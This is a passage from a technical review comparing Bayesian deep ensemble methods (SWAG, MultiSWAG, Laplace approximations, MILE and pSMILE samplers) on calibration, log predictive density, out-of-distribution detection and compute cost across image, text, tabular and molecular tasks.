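| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.821 |

Moving the network to the SWA mean accounted for 55% to 73% of SWAG's improvement in four of the five rows, but only 7% in the last. SWA with a temperature achieved 88% to 97% of the improvement in every row, so averaging around the SWA mean added little beyond what a fitted temperature could do on these two datasets. Results on CIFAR-10 varied more. SWA alone beat SWAG for the wide ResNet, but for VGG-16, SWA with a temperature achieved only 63% of SWAG's improvement.

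Sampling had a clearer advantage when Maddox and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a different set of photographs with nearly the same classes. SWA with a temperature achieved only 48% to 62% of SWAG's improvement, because the temperature fitted to CIFAR-10 was too low for the new images. CIFAR-10 has no monkey class, so no network could label STL-10's monkeys correctly, which probably increased the benefit of low confidence.

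Maddox and colleagues also tested a small ensemble of SWAG models, using the 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Three plain networks had a negative log likelihood of 0.692 and five had 0.648, compared with 0.660 for one SWAG model and 0.618 for three. The three SWAG models did best, but they needed 90 network evaluations per prediction, and the comparison did not include an ensemble of three SWA networks. SWA alone lowered a single network's negative log likelihood from 0.947 to 0.737, so moving each member to its SWA average could explain much of the difference.

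### MultiSWAG on damaged images

Wilson and Izmailov fitted a SWAG Gaussian around every member of an ensemble and called the method MultiSWAG. The general idea was older. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) lists earlier studies that used ensembles of variational networks or of networks sampled by dropout, two of which reported better accuracy than a deep ensemble. Wilson and Izmailov also tested the missing control, MultiSWA, which is an ensemble of SWA networks without sampling.

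The experiments used 20-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur or noise, at five levels of severity. Every method had the same training budget. In the comparison across all 80 conditions, each method used ten independently trained models, but MultiSWAG needed 200 evaluations per prediction, while the other two methods needed ten.

MultiSWAG had a clearly better log likelihood than the plain ensemble on badly damaged images, even with many members. On mildly damaged images, its advantage was largest with only a few members. It also had the lowest ECE at high severity. MultiSWA also beat the plain ensemble without extra evaluations, so part of the gain came from moving the members. MultiSWAG's further advantage over MultiSWA is evidence for within-mode sampling, though mainly on images where networks tend to be overconfident. As in the Laplace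 experiments, the plain ensemble had no fitted temperature, so lower confidence alone may explain some of the advantage.

Wilson and Izmailov give a second argument from double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger. On CIFAR-100, SWAG around one network reduced the effect, and MultiSWAG removed it, even with 20% of the training labels randomly reshuffled. This is weak evidence for sampling within modes, because the experiment compared MultiSWAG only with single networks and single SWAG models, not with a plain ensemble. The error fell as the number of independent models grew, so between-mode averaging might have removed the effect by itself.

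### Thirty networks for each task

Jordahn and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether local sampling still helps as the ensemble grows. They used two sizes of wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the smaller one on CIFAR-100. They also trained a network to predict the energy of molecules in the QM9 dataset, and a small text network on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. For each of these five combinations of network and dataset, they trained 30 networks from different random starts, then built 30 random ensembles each of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

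Every trained network also received three local approximations:

- SWAG, with the constant-rate phase starting from the trained network
- a last-layer Laplace approximation
- the same Laplace approximation reshaped by a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that can turn a Gaussian into a less regular distribution

All three start from the same trained networks as the plain ensemble, so differences in the original training can't explain the results. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the Laplace prior and the SWAG learning rate to maximize log predictive density on held-out data. They also included ensembles of SWA networks.

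The table gives each method's average rank on log predictive density, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst.

| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA networks | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

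SWAG was easily the best method for one or two networks. With five members, it performed about as well as the plain and SWA ensembles, and with ten or more, the plain ensemble ranked first. The plain ensemble also ranked first on ECE with five or more members. At 20 members, its average ECE rank was 2.2, compared with 3.2 for SWAG and 3.7 for Laplace. All methods had similar accuracy with two or more members.

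On CIFAR-100, SWAG improved calibration for a single network but worsened it for an ensemble of 20. A single plain network had an ECE of 0.066, and SWAG lowered it to 0.020. Averaging two plain networks without sampling lowered it to 0.019, but averaging 20 raised it again to 0.049. Averaging 20 SWAG models gave an ECE of 0.079, although they were slightly more accurate than the 20 plain networks (79.4% against 79.2%). This pattern would be expected if averaging first corrects overconfidence and then makes the predictions underconfident, and sampling makes them more underconfident still.

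With 20 members, the scores differ only slightly. On CIFAR-100, log predictive density was −0.755 for the plain ensemble, −0.772 for SWAG and −0.779 for Laplace. The reported standard errors are even smaller, but they probably understate the uncertainty because the 30 ensembles are far from independent. Each ensemble is a random set of 20 networks from the same pool of 30, so two ensembles share about 13 members on average.

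### What sampling adds after the move

The same study reports scores for plain, SWA and SWAG ensembles, so the effects of moving and averaging can be compared in single networks and in large ensembles. Positive numbers in the table are improvements in log predictive density. QM9 is a regression task, so its numbers are on a different scale from the others.

| Task | Moving, 1 member | Averaging, 1 member | Moving, 20 members | Averaging, 20 members |
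|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | +0.012 | +0.030 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | +0.024 | +0.045 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.020 | +0.042 | +0.001 | −0.018 |
| SST-2 | −0.074 | +0.085 | −0.032 | +0.023 |
| QM9 | +0.069 | −0.008 | +0.068 | −0.042 |

For single networks, averaging around the SWA mean helped on four of the five tasks, and by more than moving the weights to that mean did. In ensembles of 20, averaging helped on only two tasks, and on both it only partly offset the harm from moving. On QM9, SWAG's entire advantage over the plain ensemble came from moving, and an ensemble of SWA networks did better than either.

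SWA did badly on SST-2. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the text networks, which they trained from scratch on little data, were already overfitting and that further training made this worse. The split in the table is approximate because they chose the learning rates for SWA and SWAG separately, so the SWAG Gaussian may be centered slightly away from the SWA network.

### Ablations

Jordahn and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out why sampling stopped helping. With 20 members, the scores for every method and dataset had leveled off by 200 samples in total, so the 200 they used, ten per member, were probably enough. Giving each member the same number of samples was slightly better than drawing members at random, except for SWAG on SST-2.

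Allowing the members to have unequal weights didn't help either, because the fitted shares π_k were almost equal. Their evenness was 0.99997 for CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 for CIFAR-100, on a scale where 1 means exactly equal. In an ensemble of 20, an evenness of 0.99997 means that the shares typically differ from 5% by less than 0.1 percentage points. If some modes had predicted much better than others, the shares should have been less even.

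The most informative test changed the width of the Gaussians. Jordahn and colleagues multiplied every covariance by a number λ between 0.001 and 1, which multiplies a sample's typical distance from the center by √λ. At λ = 0.001, SWAG is practically an SWA ensemble and Laplace is practically a plain ensemble. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, shrinking the Gaussians improved log predictive density in every case except SWAG with five members on CIFAR-10.

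For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate values of the width λ beat both the full-width Gaussians and the plain ensemble. The advantage was clearest with five or ten members and shrank as the ensemble grew. This is the best evidence in the study that a little local sampling can help an ensemble, but it comes from one dataset and one sampler. The curves also show scores on the test images, so a user who chose λ on other data might gain less.

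The width also depends closely on tuning. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the Laplace prior for a single CIFAR-10 network while sampling its outputs, then predicted with the probit formula. ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.146, and log predictive density fell from −0.208 to −0.358. When they used the probit formula for tuning as well, log predictive density recovered to −0.201. A prior that described real uncertainty about the weights should not depend so heavily on how the final average is computed, so the tuned prior seems to work largely as a calibration setting.

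The overall pattern held for other designs. Jordahn and colleagues had replaced batch normalization, which standardizes values inside a network, because its statistics must be recomputed for every SWAG sample. When they restored it for the Laplace comparison on CIFAR-100, the plain ensemble of 20 still did better, scoring −0.672 against −0.708. Ensembles sampled by dropout did beat plain ensembles on SST-2 and QM9 even at 20 members, but dropout also changes the original training, so better regularization may explain those two results.

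### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Local sampling did better at recognizing inputs unlike the training data. Jordahn and colleagues tested the image networks on house numbers and on the other CIFAR dataset, the film-review networks on financial news, and the QM9 networks on molecules from another collection. Small ensembles with local sampling had higher AUROC than plain ones and better log predictive density on ordinary test data. Ensembles of 10 or 20 members with local sampling kept a very small advantage in AUROC, but predicted worse probabilities on ordinary data than plain ones.

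The best method for detection varied with the dataset and network. On QM9, SWAG ensembles beat plain ones, but SWA ensembles beat both, which again suggests that the gain came from moving the members rather than sampling around them. Eschenhagen and colleagues found hardly any benefit from MultiSWAG in their detection tests. For CIFAR-10 networks, MultiSWAG raised the plain ensemble's AUROC by 0.2 points on house numbers but lowered it by 0.4 on classrooms and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. It lowered average confidence on the house numbers from 62.8% to 57.0%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images, so the ranking of images by confidence hardly changed.

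Adding local sampling to a large ensemble is therefore worthwhile only if detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more than the quality of the predicted probabilities on ordinary inputs. A system could also use the sampled predictions to flag unfamiliar inputs and the plain ensemble's average for its forecasts, but it would have to run both.

### Why large ensembles stop benefiting

Jordahn and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that the local approximations are too crude, because SWAG and Laplace assume a Gaussian and the Laplace methods ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers. Their results suggest that the Gaussian shape is not the main problem. The normalizing flow removed that restriction for the last layer, but in ensembles of 20 on CIFAR-100 it lowered log predictive density from −0.779 to −0.805, and a longer flow lowered it further, to −0.820. On QM9, the flow raised the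 score from 3.355 to 3.390. These experiments did not test a more accurate distribution over all the weights.

A better-supported explanation is that they tuned each member separately. The best spread for a single network has to correct all of that network's overconfidence. In an ensemble, disagreement between members already corrects much of it, so the same spread overcorrects. This explanation fits the rise in ECE on CIFAR-100, the benefit from shrinking the Gaussians, and Wu and Gales's result on averaging calibrated members, which Jordahn and colleagues cite. Tuning one common width for the whole ensemble would be an easy remedy, and the experiment with λ suggests it would recover most of the loss.

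Poorly chosen priors could also contribute, as could the fact that a Gaussian in weight space treats two weight settings differently even when they compute the same function. The study doesn't test either possibility, although tuning the prior variance for the Laplace methods should have removed the simplest problem with the priors.

Jordahn and colleagues didn't fit a temperature to the final average of each ensemble. If most of SWAG's loss at 20 members is underconfidence, a temperature below 1 could remove much of it. The plain ensemble on CIFAR-100 was probably underconfident too, so it would also improve. The results are therefore good evidence against adding individually tuned samplers to a large ensemble and using the raw average, but weaker evidence that the samples contain no useful information.

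The findings are compatible with Wilson and Izmailov's. Both studies found the largest benefit with few members. Wilson and Izmailov found that the benefit persisted as more members were added when images were badly corrupted, because predictions averaged over many networks were still too confident on those images. Jordahn and colleagues measured log predictive density only on ordinary test data.

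### Memory and training time

A plain ensemble of K networks, each with P weights, stores K·P numbers. A SWAG ensemble stores about K·P·R, because each member also keeps R deviations of P numbers each. Jordahn and colleagues used R = 100 for most networks. With 10 million weights at four bytes each, 20 plain networks take 0.8 gigabytes, while two SWAG members take about 8.2. A user could draw the samples in advance and delete the Gaussians, but ten saved samples from each of two members take as much memory as 20 separate networks.

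The last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less storage when the output layer is small, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend it when memory is limited. It needs a simplified covariance matrix when there are many classes, as in ImageNet.

SWAG can also take a lot of extra training. Jordahn and colleagues trained the smaller image network for 100 epochs and ran the constant-rate phase for another 100, so one SWAG model took as much training as two plain networks. The two plain networks scored better on both CIFAR-10 (−0.175 against −0.180) and CIFAR-100 (−0.885 against −0.960). For the larger network, the phase added only 25 epochs to 200, and one SWAG model scored better than two plain networks (−0.146 against −0.161).

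Tuning the learning rate required far more training, because Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 rates for every network. For the smaller image network, this added 2,100 epochs per member. A user could instead find one good rate and reuse it, or follow Maddox and colleagues, who ran the constant-rate phase within the last 140 epochs of a 300-epoch run.

### With only two members

The case for local sampling is much stronger when an ensemble is limited to two members. The table compares the log predictive density of methods using two members with that of a plain five-member ensemble.

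| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10, larger network | CIFAR-100 | SST-2 | QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plain networks | −0.175 | −0.161 | −0.885 | −0.397 | 3.268 |
| 2 SWA networks | −0.167 | −0.160 | −0.876 | −0.458 | 3.331 |
| 2 Laplace models | −0.171 | −0.153 | −0.884 | −0.397 | 3.279 |
| 2 SWAG models | −0.160 | −0.136 | −0.863 | −0.398 | 3.306 |
| 5 plain networks | −0.151 | −0.134 | −0.799 | −0.393 | 3.331 |

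On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, two SWAG models gave 93% of the improvement that three more plain networks would bring. On CIFAR-100 they gave only 26%, and on SST-2 sampling made almost no difference. The best choice depends on what limits the user to two networks. SWAG is attractive if each training run is very long, the constant-rate phase is short by comparison, and predictions don't have to be fast. If predictions do have to be fast, two SWA networks are an alternative, because they need no more evaluations than two plain ones and matched five plain networks on QM9. The SST-2 result is a reason to check them on held-out data first. If memory is the limit, the last-layer Laplace approximation is practical, but its gains are smaller. In each case it is worth fitting a temperature first, because this takes almost no computation and these comparisons don't show how much of the advantage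 would remain afterward.

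## Experiments that run a Markov chain from every member

A Markov chain moves in small steps through the region of good weights around a trained network and saves some of the weights along the way. Its samples can follow a region of any shape, whereas SWAG and the Laplace approximation assume that the good weights form a Gaussian cloud. Experiments with chains that move all the weights therefore test more directly than Jordahn and colleagues could whether crude local approximations limit the benefit of sampling in large ensembles.

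### How a chain samples weights

The simplest version, Langevin sampling, is ordinary training with added noise. From the current weights θ, a step of size ε leads to

θ + ε ∇ log p(θ | D) + √(2ε) z

where ∇ log p(θ | D) is the gradient of the log posterior and z contains one standard Gaussian number per weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards a peak and the noise pushes them away from it. Over many steps the two balance, and the chain visits weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice, sampling goes as follows:

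1. Start from some setting of the weights, such as a trained network.
2. Take a few thousand steps and discard the results. This warm-up gives the chain time to move from its starting point to typical weights.
3. Take more steps and save the weights at regular intervals, for example every hundredth step.
4. Average the predictions of the saved networks.

In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of error. A single weight θ is enough to illustrate them. Suppose its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is then −θ, and each step moves θ to (1 − ε)θ + √(2ε) z. The chain's variance v settles where v = (1 − ε)²v + 2ε, which gives v = 1/(1 − ε/2). The discretization error is the difference between this and the correct variance of 1. At ε = 1 the chain's variance is 2, and at ε = 0.1 it is 1.05.

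Smaller steps reduce that error but slow the chain down. Weights ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.35 at ε = 0.1 and 0.90 at ε = 0.01, so ten more steps at the smaller size add little new information. Having too few distinct samples causes Monte Carlo error. A bad starting point also affects the chain for more steps, and the error this causes is the initialization error.

A standard correction, Metropolis–Hastings, removes the discretization error by rejecting some steps at random. In a network with many weights, it would reject nearly every step unless the steps were tiny. Samplers for large networks therefore usually omit it, which leaves a small bias.

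### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, cyclical sampling and cold posteriors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights momentum, so they travel further before turning back. It normally needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it for modern networks to see how a close approximation of the posterior would behave. They used 512 specialised processors, far more computation than any practical method could use. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted better than deep ensembles on ordinary test data but did surprisingly badly under distribution shift, and on artificially corrupted images it could do worse than a single trained network.

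*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains how this can happen. Suppose 100 pixels at the edge of the image are zero in every training example. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. These weights are zero at the peak of the posterior but random in a sample from it. If noise in a test image sets all 100 pixels to 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the input to a hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The noise would not affect a network at the peak. More faithful sampling can therefore make predictions worse on unfamiliar inputs, even though people often want it for such inputs.

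Other researchers looked for samplers that need less computation. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients from small batches of data and the same kind of step-size cycle as snapshot ensembles. Large steps at the start of each cycle move the weights to a new region, and small noisy steps at the end collect several samples there. A single run is thus meant to sample both between and within modes, although Fort and colleagues found less diversity in such a run than among independent networks.

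A dispute about temperature arose at about the same time. This temperature, T, is unrelated to the one that rescales logits. It changes the distribution that the chain samples to

p_T(θ) ∝ p(θ | D)^(1/T)

For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T, so T = 0.01 makes a sample's typical distance from the peak ten times smaller. If each member of a deep ensemble is at a peak, samples from chains started at the members converge to the members themselves as T approaches zero. Temperature therefore controls how widely the chains sample within each mode.

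Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that sampling at T = 1 gave worse predictions than ordinary training, while temperatures well below 1 gave better ones. This "cold posterior effect" suggested that something was wrong with the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found little sign of the effect and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, likewise attribute much of the effect to augmentation and to the choice of likelihood, and regard the simple Gaussian prior as a reasonable default. These explanations may resolve the doubt about the posterior, but a user still has to choose T, and within-mode sampling adds little if the best value for prediction is close to zero.

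### MILE

In a Bayesian deep ensemble, the trained members supply the modes, so the chains can be short and don't have to cross between modes. The prediction is an equally weighted average of the samples from all the chains.

The first version, from 2024, used an automatically tuned form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo called NUTS, and sampling took far longer than training. MILE, short for Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles, replaced it with a sampler whose weights move at constant speed:

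dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)[∇ log p(θ | D)/(d − 1) dt + η dW]

Here u is the unit vector in the direction of travel, d is the number of weights, and dW is random noise of strength η. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any push along u, so the gradient and the noise can change the direction of travel but not the speed. Exact motion would conserve a quantity called energy, so changes in energy measure the error from taking finite steps. The program adjusts the step size to keep these changes small.

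Every chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and the program keeps 1,000 or 100 of the samples. Because the number of steps is fixed, the running time is predictable. On a bicycle-rental dataset, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and sampling took another 5.4, compared with 48.3 minutes for NUTS.

The table gives log predictive densities from the MILE experiments. The ensembles had 8 to 12 members, and MILE ran one chain from each.

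| Task | Weights | Single network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| Income above a threshold | 2,386 | −0.334 | −0.315 | −0.318 | −0.313 |
| Clothing images, smaller network | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Clothing images, larger network | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
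| Film reviews, fixed word vectors | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |
| Film reviews, trained word vectors | 68,448 | −0.550 | −0.546 | −0.544 | −0.544 |

On the radar data, one chain was much better than the whole deep ensemble, and further chains added almost nothing. But for the smaller network on clothing images, most of the improvement came from separate networks. MILE did not improve results on film reviews when the chain also sampled the word vectors. These results don't support a general rule that between-mode diversity matters more, at least for small networks.

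Part of the improvement probably comes from better individual networks. For the larger clothing network, accuracy rose from 89.0% for a single network to 91.9% for one chain, about the same as the deep ensemble's 91.8%. On a regression task about buildings' energy needs, MILE cut the ensemble's root mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.034. The chains seem likely to have moved to weights that fit the problem better, because averaging predictions around weights that were already near the best in their regions would hardly have cut the error by 72%.

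Sommer and colleagues compared the variation between different parts of each MILE chain with the variation within those parts. The result is close to 1 when all parts cover the same range, and statisticians usually require it to be below 1.1 or 1.01. MILE's values were lower than NUTS's but still notably above both limits, so the chains were still drifting within their own regions.

### pSMILE

MILE uses the full training set at every step, which takes too much computation for large datasets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts MILE to small batches. A gradient from a small batch equals the full gradient plus a random error, and the adapted sampler uses this error as its noise instead of adding more.

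They proved that, as the step size approaches zero, this gives the correct distribution if and only if the error is equally large in all directions. In real networks the error varies greatly between weights. Their method, pSMILE, therefore keeps a running estimate of each weight's gradient noise and rescales the weights to even it out. It also undoes any step whose energy error is in roughly the top 2%. When they removed this safeguard from a simpler version of the sampler, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

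The rescaling treats each weight separately and leaves some bias, so pSMILE may not sample the exact posterior. Its predictions are a better test, and the table compares them with those of a plain ensemble, cyclical sampling and an older small-batch sampler, SGHMC. All methods used eight members for an 11-million-weight ResNet on CIFAR-10, and four members for a 22-million-weight vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs from ImageNet. The "individual loss" appears to be the average negative log likelihood of the separate networks or samples, before averaging their predictions.

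| Method | CIFAR-10 log predictive density | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 individual loss | Imagenette log predictive density | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.451 | −0.986 | 76.9% | 1.496 |
| Cyclical sampling | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.406 | −0.782 | 76.4% | 3.495 |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.494 | −0.784 | 75.8% | 1.293 |
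| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.390 | −0.771 | 77.3% | 1.199 |

These are much larger improvements than Jordahn and colleagues found for SWAG or Laplace ensembles. The individual losses suggest that pSMILE did better than the plain ensemble because it averaged better networks. On CIFAR-10, the loss of its samples was 0.061 lower on average than that of the trained networks, while the gain from averaging was 0.130, compared with 0.148 for the plain ensemble. On Imagenette, the samples' loss was 0.297 lower, and the gain from averaging was 0.428, compared with 0.510.

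Cyclical sampling on Imagenette is a clear exception. Its individual samples were far worse than the trained networks, but averaging their predictions worked much better than the plain ensemble. Accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement must be in the predicted probabilities. Averaging may have softened very overconfident predictions, which fitting a temperature could also have done.

The plain networks were a weak baseline. A single ResNet-18 reached only 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the one that Zamyatin and colleagues trained reached 94.1%, and their ensemble of such networks had a log predictive density of −0.152. The two designs differ, particularly in their normalization layers, but the gap is large. In the pSMILE experiments, a single network with a Laplace approximation reached 89.2%, which is 3.8 points above the plain network. Laplace approximations usually change accuracy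 very little, so different training settings probably account for most of this difference. One pSMILE chain reached 88.6%, a smaller gain of 3.2 points. Sommer and colleagues do not state how many epochs they trained the plain CIFAR-10 ensemble for or whether they used data augmentation.

The chains also added a lot of computation. Each CIFAR-10 chain took 15,000 steps with 512 images per step, equivalent to about 150 passes through the training set. Sampling took about 10% more time than training, so eight networks with chains needed about as much computation as 17 plain networks. Each prediction then took 800 network evaluations instead of eight.

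The step size also mattered a lot. On Imagenette, pSMILE scored −0.938 with a step size of 0.05, −0.893 with 0.10 and −0.771 with 0.15. At 0.20 it scored −1.059, worse than the plain ensemble. The best width was clearly above zero in this experiment, but a user would have to find it by trial and error.

### Better networks or better averages

An experiment with fewer samples per chain can help separate the two explanations. One sample per chain should bring little of the improvement if it comes from averaging within modes, but should be enough if it comes from the chains moving to better weights.

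Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, ran such an experiment while looking for a rule to decide when to stop sampling. For each new sample θ_k, their rule computes how much more probable it makes a set of validation data than a reference network θ_1 does:

S_k = L(θ_k) / L(θ_1)

Here L is the product of the probabilities a network assigns to the correct validation answers. The program multiplies these ratios as the chain runs and stops when the running product reaches 100. If the samples were independent and on average no better than the reference, the probability of the running product ever reaching 100 would be at most 1%. Successive samples from a chain are never quite independent, so the 1% bound is approximate.

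The rule is sensitive because L multiplies many probabilities. With 1,000 validation examples, a sample passes the threshold if its average log score is only 0.0046 higher than the reference's. The rule also applies to each sample separately, so it doesn't measure what averaging them would add. It is therefore a better test of whether the chain moved to better weights than of whether within-mode averaging helps.

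The table shows log predictive densities when the chains stopped early and when they ran to the end. In each cell, the first number is the average for one network or chain, and the second is for all of them together. CIFAR-10 used 32 chains, and the other tasks used 16.

| Task | Trained networks | Stopped early | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, vision transformer | −1.611 / −0.905 | −1.391 / −0.755 | −1.296 / −0.759 |
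| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | −0.414 / −0.282 | −0.372 / −0.251 | −0.324 / −0.235 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.444 / 0.555 | 0.432 / 0.727 | 0.629 / 0.763 |
| Income | −0.313 / −0.305 | −0.341 / −0.302 | −0.303 / −0.300 |

On Imagenette, stopping every chain after one sample gave 16 samples that together scored −0.755, compared with −0.905 for the 16 trained networks. Keeping 100 samples from each chain gave −0.759, so the 1,584 additional networks brought no improvement. The extra samples raised the score of a single chain from −1.391 to −1.296, but they reduced the gain from averaging between chains by almost exactly the same amount, from 0.636 to 0.537. Averaging between chains would have corrected most of what averaging within a chain had corrected.

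The results suggest that the chains helped on Imagenette by moving each network to better weights, and that averaging around those weights was unnecessary. This is an inference, because Sommer and colleagues didn't continue ordinary training for the same number of steps as a control. It is consistent with the SWAG results, in which moving a member explained much of the improvement. In practice, keeping only one sample per chain requires no more evaluations per prediction than a plain ensemble.

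The effect seems to be more than a substitute for adding members. Four pSMILE chains scored −0.771 on Imagenette in the earlier experiments, well above the −0.905 of 16 plain networks here, although the results come from different runs.

On CIFAR-10, the early samples, between one and two per chain, brought 66% of the total improvement over the deep ensemble. Averaging within chains may explain the rest, which came from later samples, but the chains may also have kept moving towards better weights.

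For bicycle rentals, the early samples were slightly worse individually than the trained networks, but their average was far better, so the samples must have differed from each other more than the trained networks did. Here the chains seem to have helped by adding diversity, mainly between chains, since each contributed fewer than two samples on average. The result also shows a limit of the stopping rule, which rejected the hypothesis of no improvement even though the typical sample had not improved on test data. This probably happened because a few very good samples can dominate an average of products.

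When the rule used the trained networks as its reference on the income data, it found no evidence that the samples were better and never stopped a chain early. The early samples in the table come from a second version of the rule, which uses the chain's own first sample as its reference. Sommer and colleagues take the first version's result as a sign that the rule avoids useless computation, since a user would keep the deep ensemble. The full set of 16,000 samples still scored slightly higher than the ensemble, at −0.300 against −0.305. Individual samples were clearly worse than the trained networks, so this improvement must come from averaging, and the rule couldn't have detected it.

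### Chains for prior-data fitted networks

The least favorable results for sampling come from the same research group. In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues tested several kinds of averaging on prior-data fitted networks, which are trained on synthetic datasets to make predictions for new tables of data. They trained TabICLv2 networks of four sizes and formed ensembles of eight (four for the largest size). They then started a pSMILE chain from every member and took ten samples from each chain.

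The table gives the relative improvement in log predictive density on 30 real classification datasets, for the ensemble over its average member and for the chains over the ensemble. The number of rows is the amount of labeled data the network receives with each prediction task.

| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | Chains, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | Chains, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
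| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 0.27% | 2.65% | 0.35% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 0.37% | 2.56% | 0.42% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.07% | 2.82% | 0.08% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 0.27% | 1.81% | 0.32% |

Separate training improved predictions by 1.7% to 3.1% at 1,000 rows, and the chains then added at most 0.37%. Their largest contribution was 0.42%, at 10,000 rows. The chains' improvement was consistent for three of the four network sizes, appearing on 22 to 26 of the 30 datasets, but was not statistically significant for the 7.5-million-weight network. SGHMC did worse and often made the ensemble's predictions slightly poorer, despite an extensive search for good settings.

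Poor use of the sampler is an unlikely explanation, because the group had developed pSMILE and tuned its step size and temperature for each network size. They chose a temperature of 0.01, which keeps samples close to the trained networks. Such a narrow distribution can have only a small effect, but higher temperatures evidently gave no better results during tuning.

Hülskamp and colleagues also tried a variational method that fits a Gaussian to all the weights during training. At 1,000 rows, averaging 64 samples from this Gaussian improved on the network at its center by 2.5% for the smallest network but only 0.2% for the largest. At 10,000 rows, averaging did not help at any network size. They concluded that a plain deep ensemble gives most of the attainable gain, without a temperature or sampler settings to tune.

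They did not run chains on their largest networks, which had 27.5 million weights, because the smaller experiments gave little reason to. Training networks separately still helped at that size. An ensemble of eight improved on its average member by about 0.8% after each of three training stages, even as the members improved, so the networks still disagreed after longer training.

Another part of the study shows a danger in giving every chain equal weight. Hülskamp and colleagues created regression tasks from small random networks and ran 24 MILE chains per task as a reference for the ideal prediction. In tasks with little noise and the most data, the combined chains' predictions were too uncertain, and a prior-data fitted network predicted better. This could happen if some modes fit the data better than others. If two modes are equally wide and one fits better by 10 units of log likelihood,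 the posterior gives it about 22,000 times as much weight as the other, but averaging the chains equally gives both the same weight. These differences in fit tend to grow with the amount of data.

### Why the results differ

Sommer and Rügamer are much more optimistic in their position paper, arguing that sampling now takes about as much time as training and that small Bayesian deep ensembles can beat much larger plain ones. Their main example is the airfoil dataset, which has 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections. With a network of three small hidden layers, one chain of 1,000 samples had about the same log predictive density as 35 plain networks, and ten chains did better. Training the 35 networks took longer than running the single chain, even on ten processor cores.

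The airfoil result counts training time only. A prediction from the chain takes 1,000 network evaluations, compared with 35 for the ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that evaluation is now the main obstacle, and estimate that predictions from sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from an ordinary network. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set. The Imagenette result suggests that this could work well in some cases, since one sample per chain was as good as 100.

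Model size is an obvious difference between the two studies. The airfoil network has about 700 weights, and a chain of 60,000 steps can explore the region around one solution fairly thoroughly. The prior-data fitted networks have thousands of times as many weights, and their chains were much shorter. Sampling them took 3,000 to 4,000 gradient evaluations, about 10% to 17% of the maximum number of training steps, whereas sampling the CIFAR-10 ResNet took longer than training it. The shorter chains therefore had less opportunity to reach better weights. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet and the vision transformer were larger than any network in the table above and gained more from their chains.

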